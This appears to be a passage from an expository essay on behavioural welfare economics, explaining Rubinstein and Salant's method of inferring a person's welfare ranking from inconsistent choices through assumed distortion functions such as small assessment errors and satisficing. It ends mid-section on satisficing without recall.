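# Inferring welfare preferences from inconsistent choices with an assumed model of distortion

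## Inconsistent choices and what a frame is

Economists usually infer what is good for people from what they choose. This inference fails when someone's choices conflict, for example because they change with the default setting, the order of a list or the wording of a question. Behavioural welfare economics studies what an observer can still conclude about a person's welfare in such cases. In *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, Rubinstein and Salant (2012) proposed one method, which is to assume a particular account of how circumstances distort choice and then identify every ranking of the options that could have produced the observed behaviour.

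They begin with the example of a person who often chooses from sets of options drawn from a, b and c, which always appear in alphabetical order. On Mondays the person takes c when available, and otherwise a. On Fridays the person takes a when available, and otherwise c.

| Options on offer | Choice on Mondays | Choice on Fridays |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | c | a |
| a, b | a | a |
| a, c | c | a |
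| b, c | c | c |

Each column makes sense by itself. On Mondays the person chooses as if they ranked c first, then a, then b, and on Fridays as if they ranked a first, then c, then b. Option b comes last on both days, so the two rankings differ only in the order of a and c. We can't tell from the table alone whether this person is better off with a or with c.

### Orderings and revealed preference

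In this literature, an ordering is a strict ranking of all the options. Of any two options, one ranks above the other, and if x ranks above y and y above z, then x ranks above z. A menu is the set of options open to the person on one occasion. A choice function assigns each possible menu one of its options, so each column of choices in the table is a choice function.

Few choice functions fit a ranking of the options. Three options make three menus of two and one menu of three, which allows 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 different choice functions. There are only six ways to rank three options, so only six of these functions fit a ranking, as Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) point out in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*. If someone takes a from {a, b}, b from {b, c} and c from {a, c}, their choices don't fit a ranking, whatever they take from all three, because no ranking can put a above b, b above c and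 c above a.

A condition called property α separates the six from the other eighteen. It requires that if the person picks x from a menu, the person still picks x after other options are removed. Anyone who chooses by an ordering satisfies this, since the best of many options is still the best of fewer. Conversely, anyone who satisfies property α chooses by an ordering, which we can find by offering the person every option, recording the choice, removing it, and repeating until nothing is left. On Mondays this gives c from {a, b, c}, then a from {a, b}, then b, so the list is c, a, b. For any menu, the person picked the option that comes earliest in the list when everything on the menu was still available, so by property α the person also picks it from the menu. The list therefore predicts every choice. No other list does, because any two different orderings rank some pair differently and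 so predict different choices from that pair.

Economists more often state the condition as the weak axiom of revealed preference, or WARP. Under WARP, a person who chooses x from a menu containing y never chooses y from a menu containing x. Rubinstein and Salant (2008) note in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* that WARP is equivalent to property α when the person picks exactly one option from each menu. A person who picks a from {a, b, c} but b from {a, b} violates WARP, because both menus contain a and b.

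Osborne and Rubinstein report choices like this from two questions about cameras that some 1,300 people each answered online. Between camera A (average rating 9.1, 6 megapixels) and camera B (rating 8.3, 9 megapixels), 52% took B. When camera C (rating 8.1, 7 megapixels), worse than B on both counts, was also on the menu, 68% took B and only 2% took C. Under WARP, anyone who takes B from the three cameras would also take it from the two, so B's share should not rise when C is added, but it rose by 16 percentage points.

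WARP takes its name from the principle of revealed preference, the working rule by which economists infer a person's attitudes to the options from their choices. In their 2008 chapter, Rubinstein and Salant distinguish two kinds of preference that this rule treats as one. Behavioural preferences are the ranking that describes what someone chooses. Mental preferences are the person's actual attitude to the options, and these reflect the person's well-being. The chapter's most extreme case is a man who, through some fault in how he makes decisions, always picks whatever makes him least happy. His choices satisfy WARP, but the ordering they reveal is the reverse of what is good for him. Consistent choices on Mondays therefore don't prove that the Monday ranking is the right one, and the same is true of Fridays. The aim is to find the welfare ordering, which is the unobserved strict ranking of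 all the options that reflects what is good for the person.

### Choice with frames

An ordinary choice function allows only one choice from {a, c}, regardless of the day, but the person in the example chooses a on some days and c on others. An observer could pool the days and record both a and c as choices from {a, c}, but this would discard the most informative fact in the table, that the choice follows the day. The pooled record looks like that of somebody who is indifferent between a and c and prefers either to b. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, warn that such apparent indifference need not mean that the person is indifferent or undecided. They propose recording the circumstance along with the choice.

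An extended choice function C assigns one option, C(A, f), to every pair (A, f), where A is a menu and f is a frame. In the example, C({a, c}, Monday) = c and C({a, c}, Friday) = a. These choices no longer contradict each other, because the function assigns them to different pairs.

A frame is a detail of the choice situation that affects what a person chooses but that an observer judges irrelevant to the person's welfare. Salant and Rubinstein mention the order of candidates on a ballot, the item an online shop marks as the default, and a casino table on the front page of a holiday catalogue. A frame can also be a deadline or the number of options a person has the attention to consider.

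One of the experiments in Osborne and Rubinstein comes close to a pure case. About 4,000 people chose between two roulettes, which the experimenters described by the chance and payoff of each colour:

| Roulette | White | Red | Green | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90%: $0 | 6%: $45 | 1%: $30 | 3%: −$15 |
| B | 90%: $0 | 7%: $45 | 1%: −$10 | 2%: −$15 |

About 51% took A. The usual explanation is that people cancel the colours that look alike and then decide on green, where A is far better. The experimenters also offered both gambles with one colour of each split in two. In A, the 3% chance of losing $15 became a 1% chance under green and a 2% chance under yellow. In B, the 7% chance of winning $45 became 6% under red and 1% under a new colour, black. In this layout, B is at least as good as A for every colour, and 93% took it. Splitting the colours did not change the chances of winning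 or losing each sum. It is hard to see how the number of colours could matter to anyone's welfare, so the layout is a frame.

Other circumstances look like frames but are not. In a story from Luce and Raiffa, which Osborne and Rubinstein retell, a man in an unfamiliar restaurant chooses salmon at $2.50 over steak at $4.00. The waiter then tells him that fried snails and frog's legs are also available. The man detests both, yet he changes his order to steak. His choices formally violate WARP, but the switch is sensible because he has learned something about the steak. A kitchen that offers snails and frog's legs is probably a good one, so the steak is probably better than he had feared. Salant and Rubinstein give the example of a matchmaker who picks a man for a particular woman. The notation would allow the woman to count as the frame, but matching the same man to a different woman is a different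 outcome, and any reasonable evaluation would take that difference into account.

Describing meat as "25% fat" or "75% lean" conveys the same fact, so the wording is easy to classify as a frame. A "best-seller" banner is harder to classify. Cheung and Masatlioglu (2025), in *Frame-Dependent Random Utility*, observe that consumers may take such a cue as relevant to their own preferences, and a shopper who trusts other buyers may be right to treat it that way. The observer therefore has to judge whether a detail counts as a frame, because the choices show only that it made a difference.

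### Behavioural data sets

If a person's choices satisfy WARP within each frame, the construction that turned Monday's choices into the list c, a, b works for each frame separately and gives one ordering per frame. Salant and Rubinstein call an extended choice function of this type a Salient Consideration function. The idea is that each frame makes one way of ranking the options salient.

Their model of default bias shows how this works. Suppose x, y and z are worth 1, 2 and 3 to a customer, and the shop's marking an item as the default adds 1.5 to its apparent value. With x as the default, its apparent value is 2.5, and the customer acts on the ranking z, x, y. With y as the default the ranking is y, z, x, and with z it is z, y, x. An observer who sees the choices but not the numbers finds three orderings, each consistent by itself.

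With some kinds of framing, choices are inconsistent even within a single frame. Suppose a person looks only at the first two options on any menu, where options are listed in the order x, y, z, and likes z best and x least. From {x, y, z} this person picks y, because they never see z. From {y, z} they pick z. The frame is the same both times, since the person considers only the first two options, but the choices violate WARP, so no ordering describes behaviour in that frame.

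Where the orderings do exist, Rubinstein and Salant collect them into a behavioural data set, written Λ: the set of all preference orderings that the person displays in at least one circumstance. For the Monday and Friday chooser, with ≻ for "ranks above",

Λ = {c ≻ a ≻ b, a ≻ c ≻ b}.

Λ is a set, so it contains each ordering only once, however often the person displayed it. Someone who displays one ordering on fifty Mondays and another on one Friday has the same Λ as someone who displays each ordering once. Λ also doesn't include which frame went with which ordering, so it suits an observer who knows that the person's behaviour varies but has no record of what set off each variation. A fully consistent person's Λ has one member.

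The orderings can also come from what people say. Rubinstein and Salant give the example of someone who ranks political parties as Left, Centre, Right on one occasion and Centre, Right, Left on the next. These two rankings form a data set just as two days of shopping would, provided that nothing about the occasions affects which party is better for the person.

Researchers who repeat their questions regularly find such reversals. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the one available kidney, and repeated some pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order of presentation. On the controversial pairs, participants departed from their usual answer about 10–18% of the time. In the larger of their two studies, only 5 of 52 people answered every repeated pair consistently.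 In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) followed 404 people through three to five sessions and found average reversal rates of about 6–20%, with more reversals where the comparison involved more trade-offs. These were moral judgements about strangers, not reports of what was good for the respondents. They also concerned single pairs, whereas a behavioural data set needs a complete ranking from each occasion, which takes a ranking task or many pairwise questions. Still, the studies give some idea of how often people contradict themselves when only the day and the layout of the question have changed.

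### What the method assumes

Rubinstein and Salant rely on three assumptions to infer the person's welfare from Λ. They state two outright and present the third, that an observer can specify the distorting mechanism, as a requirement of welfare analysis.

1. One welfare ordering exists. It lies behind all the orderings in Λ and stays the same while they vary, so the person in the example has a single true ranking of a, b and c on Mondays and Fridays alike. This leaves out people who have no settled view and make up an answer when someone asks for one, a pattern that survey researchers have documented since the 1960s, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, recount.

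2. The varying circumstances do not bear on welfare. If c were fish, and fresh fish arrived on Mondays, the day would be a good reason to rank c higher, and both orderings could be correct. The assumption also leaves out someone who has thought again between two surveys and changed their mind, a case that Keswani and colleagues distinguish from fatigue and wandering attention.

3. An observer can specify the distorting mechanism, that is, can say for each possible welfare ordering which orderings the person might display. The Monday and Friday chooser might go down the alphabetical list and stop at the first option that seems good enough, with a standard that shifts from day to day. Or the person might misjudge the value of the options slightly, and so sometimes swap two that are next to each other in the true ranking. These are different claims about why behaviour varies while the welfare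 ordering stays fixed. In Rubinstein and Salant's view, an observer has to make some claim of this kind before even discussing whether the person prefers a to c.

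## The distortion function and the preferences it leaves possible

Rubinstein and Salant express the assumed mechanism as a distortion function, D. For each ordering ≻ that could be the person's welfare ordering, D(≻) is the set of all orderings that someone with that welfare ordering might display. The function runs from welfare to behaviour, and the observer, who sees only behaviour, has to work backwards. An ordering ≻ is D-consistent with the data set Λ if every ordering in Λ is one of its possible distortions:

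Λ ⊆ D(≻).

The candidate set contains every ordering that passes this test:

{≻ : Λ ⊆ D(≻)}.

With few options, the observer can find the possible welfare preferences by checking every welfare ordering. Three options allow six. For each, the observer lists the orderings it could produce under D, and keeps the welfare ordering if that list includes every ordering in the data.

In the simplest case, rational choice, a person always acts on their welfare ordering and so displays only that ordering, which means D_R(≻) = {≻}. If Λ has one member, that ordering is the only candidate. If Λ has two members, there are no candidates, because D_R(≻) cannot contain both. The Monday and Friday chooser's behavior is therefore inconsistent with rational choice.

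The man who always picks whatever makes him least happy has a different distortion function, in which D(≻) contains only the reverse of ≻. If he displays the ordering c, a, b, his welfare ordering must be b, a, c. A D that lets any welfare ordering turn into any displayed ordering is useless, because it fits any data and rules out no welfare ordering.

### Empty, single and larger candidate sets

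If the candidate set is empty, no welfare ordering could have produced the data through D. The observer then usually rejects D, but other assumptions may also be wrong. For instance, the person may have changed their mind between two observations.

If only one candidate remains and D is correct, the observer knows the person's whole ranking. But having a single candidate is not evidence that D is correct. For example, the reversal function leaves exactly one candidate for anyone who displays just one ordering, and that candidate would be wrong for nearly everybody.

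When several candidate orderings remain, the true one is among them, but the data can't single it out. A comparison between two options is identified if all the candidates agree on it, so the observer may learn that a is better than b without learning where c belongs. Large candidate sets are common in practice. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) notes that, for three models of imperfectly rational choice, several versions of the same model generally fit the data even when the observer has seen a choice from every possible menu. *On the Welfare (Ir)Relevance of Two-Stage Models* (2024) measures how much this limits what the observer can learn, using experimental data and models in which people narrow down the menu before they choose. Under the best of the standard models, the data revealed only 2% of preferences, compared with 63% under rational choice. Imposing a further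 assumption on the models raised the average to about 20%.

### More data and looser assumptions

Two short facts govern how the candidate set changes.

With D fixed, more data can shrink the set of candidate preferences but never enlarge it. Suppose new observations enlarge Λ to Λ′. If ≻ is a candidate for Λ′, then D(≻) contains every ordering in Λ′ and therefore every ordering in Λ, so ≻ was already a candidate before the new observations. *Informational Requirements of Nudging* (Benkert and Netzer, 2015) uses the same property in a variant of the framework that also records frames.

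The observer can therefore work out the candidates for each observed ordering separately and keep the ones that appear on every list. Once an ordering is excluded, later observations can't restore it. This makes the method fragile, because a single distraction that D doesn't allow for can permanently exclude the person's true ordering.

A distortion function D′ is more permissive than D if D(≻) ⊆ D′(≻) for every ≻. With the data Λ fixed, if Λ ⊆ D(≻), then Λ ⊆ D′(≻), so every candidate under D is still a candidate under D′. An observer who allows for more kinds of error is therefore less likely to exclude the true preference, but will usually settle fewer comparisons, since more candidates have to agree. However, if no preference was a candidate under D, switching to D′ may give the observer a definite answer where there was none.

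Observers often have several conjectures about why someone is inconsistent. Rubinstein and Salant would discard each conjecture that the data refute and keep every ordering that is a candidate under at least one of the others. Merging the conjectures into one permissive D can give a different result. Suppose a person displays a, b, c one day and c, b, a the next. Neither rational choice nor constant reversal can explain both days. A merged D, under which the person sometimes acts on their welfare ordering and sometimes on its reverse, explains both and leaves two candidates that disagree about every pair.

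### Small assessment errors

Rubinstein and Salant model one way distortion can arise when people report their own preferences. The person sees the options as evenly spaced in value, but overestimates some and underestimates others, perhaps because they are complicated or differ in details that are easy to miss. Each error is smaller than the gap between neighbouring options.

Suppose three options are worth 3, 2 and 1, and each judgement is off by less than 1. The person might judge the best option at 2.2 and the second at 2.6, and so swap them. The best and the worst cannot swap, because they are 2 apart and two errors of less than 1 can't close that gap. The distortion function is

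D_E(≻) = {≻_f : x ≻ y ≻ z implies x ≻_f z},

where ≻_f is the ordering that the person displays. If the welfare ordering puts anything between x and z, the displayed ordering still has x above z. Only neighbours can swap, and no option can take part in two swaps at once, because it would then pass an option that was not its neighbour. Every option therefore keeps its place or moves by one.

If the welfare ordering is a, b, c, d, the person might display that ordering, swap the first two, the middle two or the last two options, or swap both the first two and the last two. These are five of the 24 possible orderings. With n options, the top one either stays in place, which leaves n − 1 to arrange, or swaps with the second, which leaves n − 2, so the number of orderings for n options is the sum of the numbers for n − 1 and n − 2. This gives the Fibonacci numbers, as *Fibonacci, Motzkin, Schroder,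 Fuss-Catalan and other Combinatorial Structures* (2019) records for orderings in which nothing moves more than one place. For ten options, the person might display 89 of about 3.6 million orderings.

The even spacing limits which people D_E describes correctly. If the three options were worth 3, 2.9 and 2.8 to someone, errors of just under 1 could put them in any order, and D_E would describe that person wrongly.

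### The party example

The respondent ranked the parties Left, Centre, Right on one occasion and Centre, Right, Left on another, which is inconsistent with rational choice. The table covers the six possible welfare orderings, assuming that assessment errors are small.

| Welfare ordering | Possible reports under D_E | Explains L, C, R? | Explains C, R, L? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, C, R | L, C, R; C, L, R; L, R, C | yes | no |
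| L, R, C | L, R, C; R, L, C; L, C, R | yes | no |
| C, L, R | C, L, R; L, C, R; C, R, L | yes | yes |
| C, R, L | C, R, L; R, C, L; C, L, R | no | yes |
| R, C, L | R, C, L; C, R, L; R, L, C | no | yes |
| R, L, C | R, L, C; L, R, C; R, C, L | no | no |

Only the ranking Centre, Left, Right is consistent with both reports, even though the respondent never gave it. Left came first in one report and last in the other. It can move only one place from its true position, so it must truly be second. Right came last in the first report, so it can't truly be first, which leaves Centre first.

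The first report alone left three candidate rankings: L, C, R; L, R, C; and C, L, R. Left is above Right in all three, but the other comparisons differ. If D_E is correct, the inconsistent respondent's mistakes help identify their full ranking after two surveys, while a respondent who gave the first report every time would still have three candidates after a hundred.

A single report settles the order of more pairs when the list is longer, because it settles every pair of options with at least one other between them. With ten options, it settles 36 of the 45 pairs and leaves only the nine neighbouring pairs open.

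### Propositions 3 and 4

Checking 3.6 million orderings by hand is not feasible, so Rubinstein and Salant reduce the problem to comparing pairs of options. They write a ≻_E b if at least one observed ordering places a above b with a third option between them.

Whenever a ≻_E b, every candidate must rank a above b. Suppose a is in place k in such a report, so that b is in place k + 2 or lower. Each option is at most one place from its true position, so the true position of a is k + 1 at the lowest and that of b is k + 1 at the highest. They can't share a position, so a is truly above b.

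Their Proposition 3 has two parts.

- (A) If ≻_E contains a cycle, such as a ≻_E b ≻_E c ≻_E a, the data set is not D_E-consistent. If ≻_E has no cycle of two or three options, the data set is D_E-consistent.
- (B) An ordering is D_E-consistent with the data if and only if it extends ≻_E, meaning that it ranks a above b whenever a ≻_E b.

The argument about places shows that every candidate extends ≻_E, which is half of part (B). It follows that there are no candidates if ≻_E has a cycle, because no ordering can extend a cyclic relation.

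To prove the other half of (B), suppose that an ordering ≻ extends ≻_E but fails to explain some report. Then there are options a ≻ x ≻ b such that the report ranks b above a. If the report puts x above both, the order is x, b, a, which gives x ≻_E a and contradicts a ≻ x. If it puts x between them, the order is b, x, a, which gives b ≻_E a and contradicts a ≻ b. If it puts x below both, the order is b, a, x, which gives b ≻_E x and contradicts x ≻ b. Every case is contradictory, so ≻ explains every report.

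Part (A) still requires showing that any cycle of four or more options implies a shorter one. Suppose the shortest cycle has four or more options and begins a ≻_E b ≻_E c ≻_E d. Some report ranks a above a third option y and y above b. At least one of c and d is not y; call it z. If the report ranks z above y, then z is above b with y in between, so z ≻_E b, which closes a cycle of two or three options. If it ranks z below y, then a ≻_E z, and the cycle can skip b. Both cases give a shorter cycle, a contradiction. With ten options, the observer therefore needs to check only 45 pairs and 120 triples for cycles. If there are none, some ordering extends ≻_E, and by part (B) it is a candidate.

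A respondent who reported the ranking L, C, R and then R, C, L would fail the test, because the first report gives L ≻_E R and the second gives R ≻_E L. Small assessment errors can't explain a complete reversal of a three-party ranking.

Proposition 4 tells the observer when just one candidate remains. If the data set is D_E-consistent, the candidate is unique if and only if every pair a and b meets at least one of two conditions:

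1. some observed ordering places a third option between a and b;
2. some option x is above both a and b in one observed ordering and below both in another.

Condition 1 determines the ranking of a and b directly. Condition 2 determines it through x. Centre and Right are an example, with Left as x. They are neighbours in both reports, but Left is above both in the first and below both in the second. The first report, L, C, R, gives L ≻_E R, and the second, C, R, L, gives C ≻_E L. Together these give C ≻_E L ≻_E R, so Centre is above Right. The same reasoning applies to any pair that meets condition 2. The two reports must rank a and b the same way, because otherwise x would be both above and below one of them under ≻_E.

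If a pair meets neither condition, every other option is either above both a and b in all the reports or below both in all of them. No chain of ≻_E comparisons can then lead from a to b, because its first step would go to an option below both, and each later step would go to an option lower than the previous one in some report, and so also below both. Likewise, no chain can lead from b to a. The data therefore allow either order, so at least two candidates remain.

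The Monday and Friday chooser is in this position. On both days, a and c are next to each other in the ranking, with b below them. Small assessment errors explain the behaviour but leave two possible rankings, c, a, b and a, c, b, so we can't tell whether the person is better off with a or with c. Assuming instead that the person satisfices, or takes the first option that is good enough, would settle the question.

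### From possible to likely

D_E separates possible reports from impossible ones without regard to how often each occurs. Suppose a respondent reports L, C, R fifty times and C, R, L once. The only candidate preference is still C, L, R, which implies that all 51 reports were mistaken. Most people would sooner believe that the one odd report was a larger error than D_E allows.

Rubinstein and Salant suggest a variant for such cases, in which D gives the probability that a person with a given welfare ordering will display each possible ordering. An observer can then look for the welfare ordering most likely to have produced the data, and can compare mechanisms by how well they fit rather than only rejecting those that the data contradict. To use frequencies, the observer must record how often each ordering occurred, which Λ leaves out.

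They trace this approach to the Marquis de Condorcet, who in 1785 treated votes as fallible judgements about which decision is best for society. Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, illustrates the reasoning with a hundred voters who split 55 to 45 between a and b. If each voter is right 60% of the time and votes independently, this split is about 58 times more probable when a is the better choice than when b is. The observer therefore concludes that a is probably better. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood estimation.

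Condorcet supposed that each voter ranks any given pair of options correctly with the same probability p, which is above one half. In one of his examples, with three options and sixty voters, 33 prefer a to b and 27 prefer b to a, 42 prefer b to c, and 35 prefer c to a, so the majorities form a cycle. Young scores each possible ranking by the number of pairwise votes that agree with it. The ranking b, c, a has the highest score, 42 + 35 + 27 = 104, and a, b, c comes next with 100. If p = 0.6, these votes are about five times as likely when b, c, a is the correct ranking as when a, b, c is.

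Condorcet did not find the correct answer for more than three options, according to Young, who extended the argument to any number. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) notes that the result coincides with a rule John Kemeny had proposed in 1959, which picks the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the votes. Counting disagreements works because, as *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* (2012) sets out, the probability of a reported ranking under this model is proportional to

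p^(number of pairs it ranks correctly) × (1 − p)^(number of pairs it reverses).

The same formula can serve as a probabilistic D for one person's reports. If someone reports L, C, R fifty times and C, R, L once, the ranking L, C, R has two pairwise disagreements with the reports and C, L, R has 51. At p = 0.6, the reports are more than 400 million times as probable if the true ranking is L, C, R as they are if it is C, L, R. But with one report of each kind, the rankings (L, C, R), (C, L, R) and (C, R, L) each have two disagreements and tie for most likely. Assuming small assessment errors singled out C, L, R from the same two reports only because D_E rules out a move of two places, which Condorcet's model treats as merely less probable.

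The observer also needs a value for p if some reports deserve more trust than others. In Young's example of a central bank choosing whether to raise interest rates, a member who has been right 90% of the time should get about 5.4 times the weight of one who has been right 60% of the time. Later inflation shows which members were right, but nothing comparable shows which of a person's reports about their own preferences were right, so an observer who weights those reports has to assume how reliable each one is. Benkert and Netzer also suggest that the observer start with a probability for each possible welfare ordering and update it as data come in.

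An observer who only wants to know which option is best for someone may need a different calculation from one who wants the whole ranking. Condorcet argued that an option which beats every other by a majority is the one most likely to be best. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, found that this is not strictly true, and that Jean-Charles de Borda's rule, which gives options points for their places in each ranking, sometimes estimates the best option more accurately.

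The inferred preferences also depend on whether errors are assumed to be independent. Conitzer and Sandholm (2005), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, asked which common voting rules give the most likely correct outcome under some model of voters' errors. Only some of the rules do if the errors are independent, but all of them do if the errors may depend on one another, so an observer free to assume any pattern of dependence could justify any of these rules. One person's reports are especially likely to share errors. Five rankings from the same bad week may all reflect one mood, and an observer who treats them as independent evidence will be too confident in the result.

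## Choosers who settle for the first good enough option

Rubinstein and Salant solve the Monday and Friday puzzle, which assuming small assessment errors did not resolve, by assuming that the person satisfices. A satisficer looks through the options in a fixed order and takes the first one that is good enough.

The idea comes from the economist Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). Simon objected that standard theory required people to rank every possible outcome and work out the best, although there was no evidence that they do this when choices are at all complicated. He suggested that people often just divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory at some aspiration level, and take the first satisfactory option when options come one at a time. In one of his examples, a man selling a house regards any price over $15,000 as satisfactory. Suppose he has to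 answer each offer before he hears the next, and buyers are ready to offer $13,000, $16,000 and $25,000 in that order. He sells for $16,000 without hearing the $25,000 offer.

Satisficing can be sensible. A recruiter may be able to tell from a short interview that a candidate is good enough, but not exactly how good, and an online shopper may not want to spend another hour comparing products. In *Satisficing*, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) survey more than sixty years of research and conclude that satisficing is typically worse than optimising under risk but can be highly effective under uncertainty. But the welfare ordering ranks only the options and leaves out the time and effort saved. The seller would be better off with $25,000 than with $16,000, even if accepting the first good offer was a reasonable policy.

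### Why the displayed ordering changes with the threshold

Let O be the order in which the person considers the options, so that aOb means a comes before b. An option passes if it meets the person's aspiration threshold. Since the threshold is a level of value, the options that pass are always the top part of the welfare ordering. They may be none of the options, the best one, the best two, and so on, up to all of them.

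We also need to know what the person does when nothing on the menu passes. Simon thought that such a person would lower the aspiration level or look for more options. Rubinstein and Salant hold the threshold and the menu fixed and consider two rules:

- **Perfect recall:** the person takes the best option on the menu.
- **No recall:** the person takes the last option they considered.

A recruiter who finds no candidate good enough may still be able to call any of them back for a second interview, which is known as perfect recall. If the earlier candidates have found other jobs, the recruiter has to settle for the last one. Kovach and Ülkü (2020), in *Satisficing with a variable threshold*, study a third possibility, in which the person chooses nothing.

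If the threshold is fixed, a satisficer's choices satisfy property α under both of Rubinstein and Salant's rules. Removing an option that the person did not take leaves the choice unchanged, because the first passing option is still the first to pass. If no option passes, the person still takes the best one under perfect recall and the last one under no recall. Each threshold therefore produces one ordering, in which every passing option ranks above every failing one and the passing options rank in order O. The failing options keep their welfare order under perfect recall, but rank in the reverse of O under no recall because the person takes whichever comes last.

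The table shows the result for someone with the welfare ordering c, a, b who considers the options alphabetically.

| Options that pass | Displayed ordering, perfect recall | Displayed ordering, no recall |
|---|---|---|
| none | c, a, b | c, b, a |
| c | c, a, b | c, b, a |
| c and a | a, c, b | a, c, b |
| c, a and b | a, b, c | a, b, c |

If the threshold varies by day, one person with one welfare ordering can display three different orderings.

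To state the distortion functions formally, let X be the set of all options. Under perfect recall, D_PR(≻) contains the ordering ≻_f if there is a set S ⊆ X, the options that pass, for which:

1. both ≻ and ≻_f rank every option in S above every option outside S;
2. ≻_f ranks the options in S according to O;
3. ≻_f ranks the options outside S according to ≻.

The no-recall function, D_NR, keeps conditions 1 and 2, but ≻_f ranks the options outside S in the reverse of O. For the person in the table,

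D_PR(c ≻ a ≻ b) = {c ≻ a ≻ b, a ≻ c ≻ b, a ≻ b ≻ c},

D_NR(c ≻ a ≻ b) = {c ≻ b ≻ a, a ≻ c ≻ b, a ≻ b ≻ c}.

With ten options, a satisficer with a given welfare ordering can display at most ten orderings under either rule, compared with 89 under small assessment errors. Satisficing is therefore a more specific claim about behaviour and easier to refute.

The threshold has to stay fixed long enough for the person's choices to show a full ordering. Simon allowed it to change between choices, rising when satisfactory options are easy to find and falling when they are hard. If it fell during a Monday, the person might take c from {a, b, c} in the morning and a from {a, c} in the afternoon. These choices would violate WARP, so the observer would have no ordering for Monday to analyse.

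### Solving the Monday and Friday puzzle

Assume that the person satisfices with perfect recall and considers the options alphabetically. On Mondays they choose c from {a, b, c}. They would have stopped at a or b if either were good enough, so neither is. Option c must be better than both, because either it is good enough or it is the best of three options that are not. The person chooses a from {a, b}, and since neither option is good enough, a must be the better of the two. The welfare ordering from best to worst is therefore c, a, b.

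If a and c are both good enough on Fridays and b is not, someone with the welfare ordering c, a, b makes exactly the Friday choices. They stop at a because it comes first, even when the better option c is also on the menu. This is the only candidate ordering, so the person is better off with c than with a.

The observer trusts Monday's ranking of a and c over Friday's because the person considers the options in alphabetical order. A satisficer can take a ahead of c just by stopping early, but can take c ahead of a only if a has failed. Friday's ordering alone leaves two possible preference rankings, (a, c, b) and (c, a, b), but it can still be used to test the mechanism. If the person had displayed (c, b, a) on Fridays, b would have to be better than a, which contradicts Monday, and the observer would reject perfect-recall satisficing.

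The answer also depends on the observer being right about the order in which the chooser considers the options. Rubinstein and Salant (2006) point out in *A model of choice from lists* that the list may exist only in the chooser's head, as when a researcher thinks of journals one after another and submits a paper to one of them.

### Proposition 1 and the uniqueness corollary

When there are more than a few options, Rubinstein and Salant divide each observed ordering into two parts. The upper tail starts with the top option and continues down for as long as each option comes later in O than the one above it. The remaining options form the lower tail. Monday's ordering (c, a, b) has the upper tail {c} and the lower tail {a, b}. Friday's ordering (a, c, b) has the upper tail {a, c} and the lower tail {b}.

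The options that pass are at the top of the ordering and in order O, so they all belong to the upper tail, and every option in the lower tail must have failed. Rubinstein and Salant write a ≻_PR b if at least one observed ordering ranks a above b and has b in its lower tail. In that case a must be better than b. If a passed, it is better because b failed, and if a also failed, the person ranked the two by welfare, so a's higher rank means it is better.

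Proposition 1 has the same form as the result for small assessment errors:

- (A) If ≻_PR contains a cycle, the data set is not D_PR-consistent. If ≻_PR never ranks two options both ways, the data set is D_PR-consistent.
- (B) An ordering is D_PR-consistent with the data if and only if it extends ≻_PR.

We have shown that every candidate extends ≻_PR. Part (B) also requires the converse, that every ordering extending ≻_PR is a candidate. Given any such ordering, suppose that exactly the upper tail passed on each occasion. The relation ≻_PR ranks every upper-tail option above every lower-tail option, so a threshold can separate them. The upper tail is in order O by definition. Any two lower-tail options are also related by ≻_PR, so the observed ordering ranks them as the welfare ordering does. All three conditions for D_PR therefore hold, and the ordering is a candidate.

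For part (A), suppose that ≻_PR never ranks two options both ways. Then for any two observed orderings f and g, the lower tail of one contains the lower tail of the other. Otherwise, some option a would be in the lower tail of f but not of g, and some option b would be in the lower tail of g but not of f. Then f would give b ≻_PR a, and g would give a ≻_PR b. For the same reason, f and g must agree about any two options that are in both lower tails. The ordering with the largest lower tail therefore contains every comparison in ≻_PR, so it is itself a candidate.

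For a perfect-recall satisficer, the proof also implies that all the information about welfare comes from this one ordering, and that the others serve only to test the mechanism. A new observation consistent with the mechanism settles further comparisons only if its lower tail is larger than any seen before. One of the displayed orderings is always a candidate, whereas under small assessment errors the only candidate in the party example was a ranking the respondent had never given.

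It follows as a corollary that a D_PR-consistent data set leaves a unique candidate if and only if, in some observed ordering, the top option comes later in O than the option ranked second. The upper tail is then a single option, and ≻_PR ranks every pair. Monday's ordering meets this condition because it ranks c first and a second, and c comes after a in the alphabet.

If no observed ordering meets the condition, the options in the smallest upper tail could be in any order. Two such options leave two possible orders, three leave six, and four leave 24. In the extreme case, where someone displays the alphabetical order on every occasion, the observer learns nothing about their welfare, since they may find every option satisfactory and take whichever comes first.

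More data doesn't always solve this. Suppose the true welfare ordering is a, c, b. If b falls below the threshold, the person displays the ranking a, c, b, and if every option meets it, they display a, b, c. The observer can never rule out c, a, b, because no threshold makes this person take c when a is available. For the same reason, an observer can never identify the whole ranking of anyone whose best option comes before their second best in O, which describes half of all possible welfare orderings.

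Whether an observer can rank two options also depends on what varies between choices. Benkert and Netzer consider a satisficer with perfect recall for whom the order of presentation changes but the number of good enough options is fixed at two or more. Suppose the welfare ordering is c, a, b, d and the best two options are good enough. The person takes whichever of a and c comes first, and would do the same if a were better than c, so an observer can't rank the two even after seeing the person's choice under every possible order. In the Monday and Friday puzzle, the observer can rank them because the threshold changes, and on Mondays it is too high for a to pass.

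### Satisficing without recall

Under the no-recall rule, no welfare ordering is consistent with Monday's choices, whatever the person chooses on Fridays. They take c from {a, b, c}, so a and b must not have been good enough. Faced with {a, b}, they should therefore go through both and end up with b, the last one they considered, but they take a.

The general test relies on the last option in O, which Rubinstein and Salant call Z. With alphabetical presentation of a, b and c, Z is c. If Z passes, it ranks lowest among the passing options, because these are in order O. If Z fails, it ranks highest among the failing options, because these are in the reverse of O. Z therefore always sits at the boundary: every option displayed above it passed, and every option displayed below it failed. This justifies the following definition:

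a ≻_NR b if some observed ordering ranks a above Z and Z above b.

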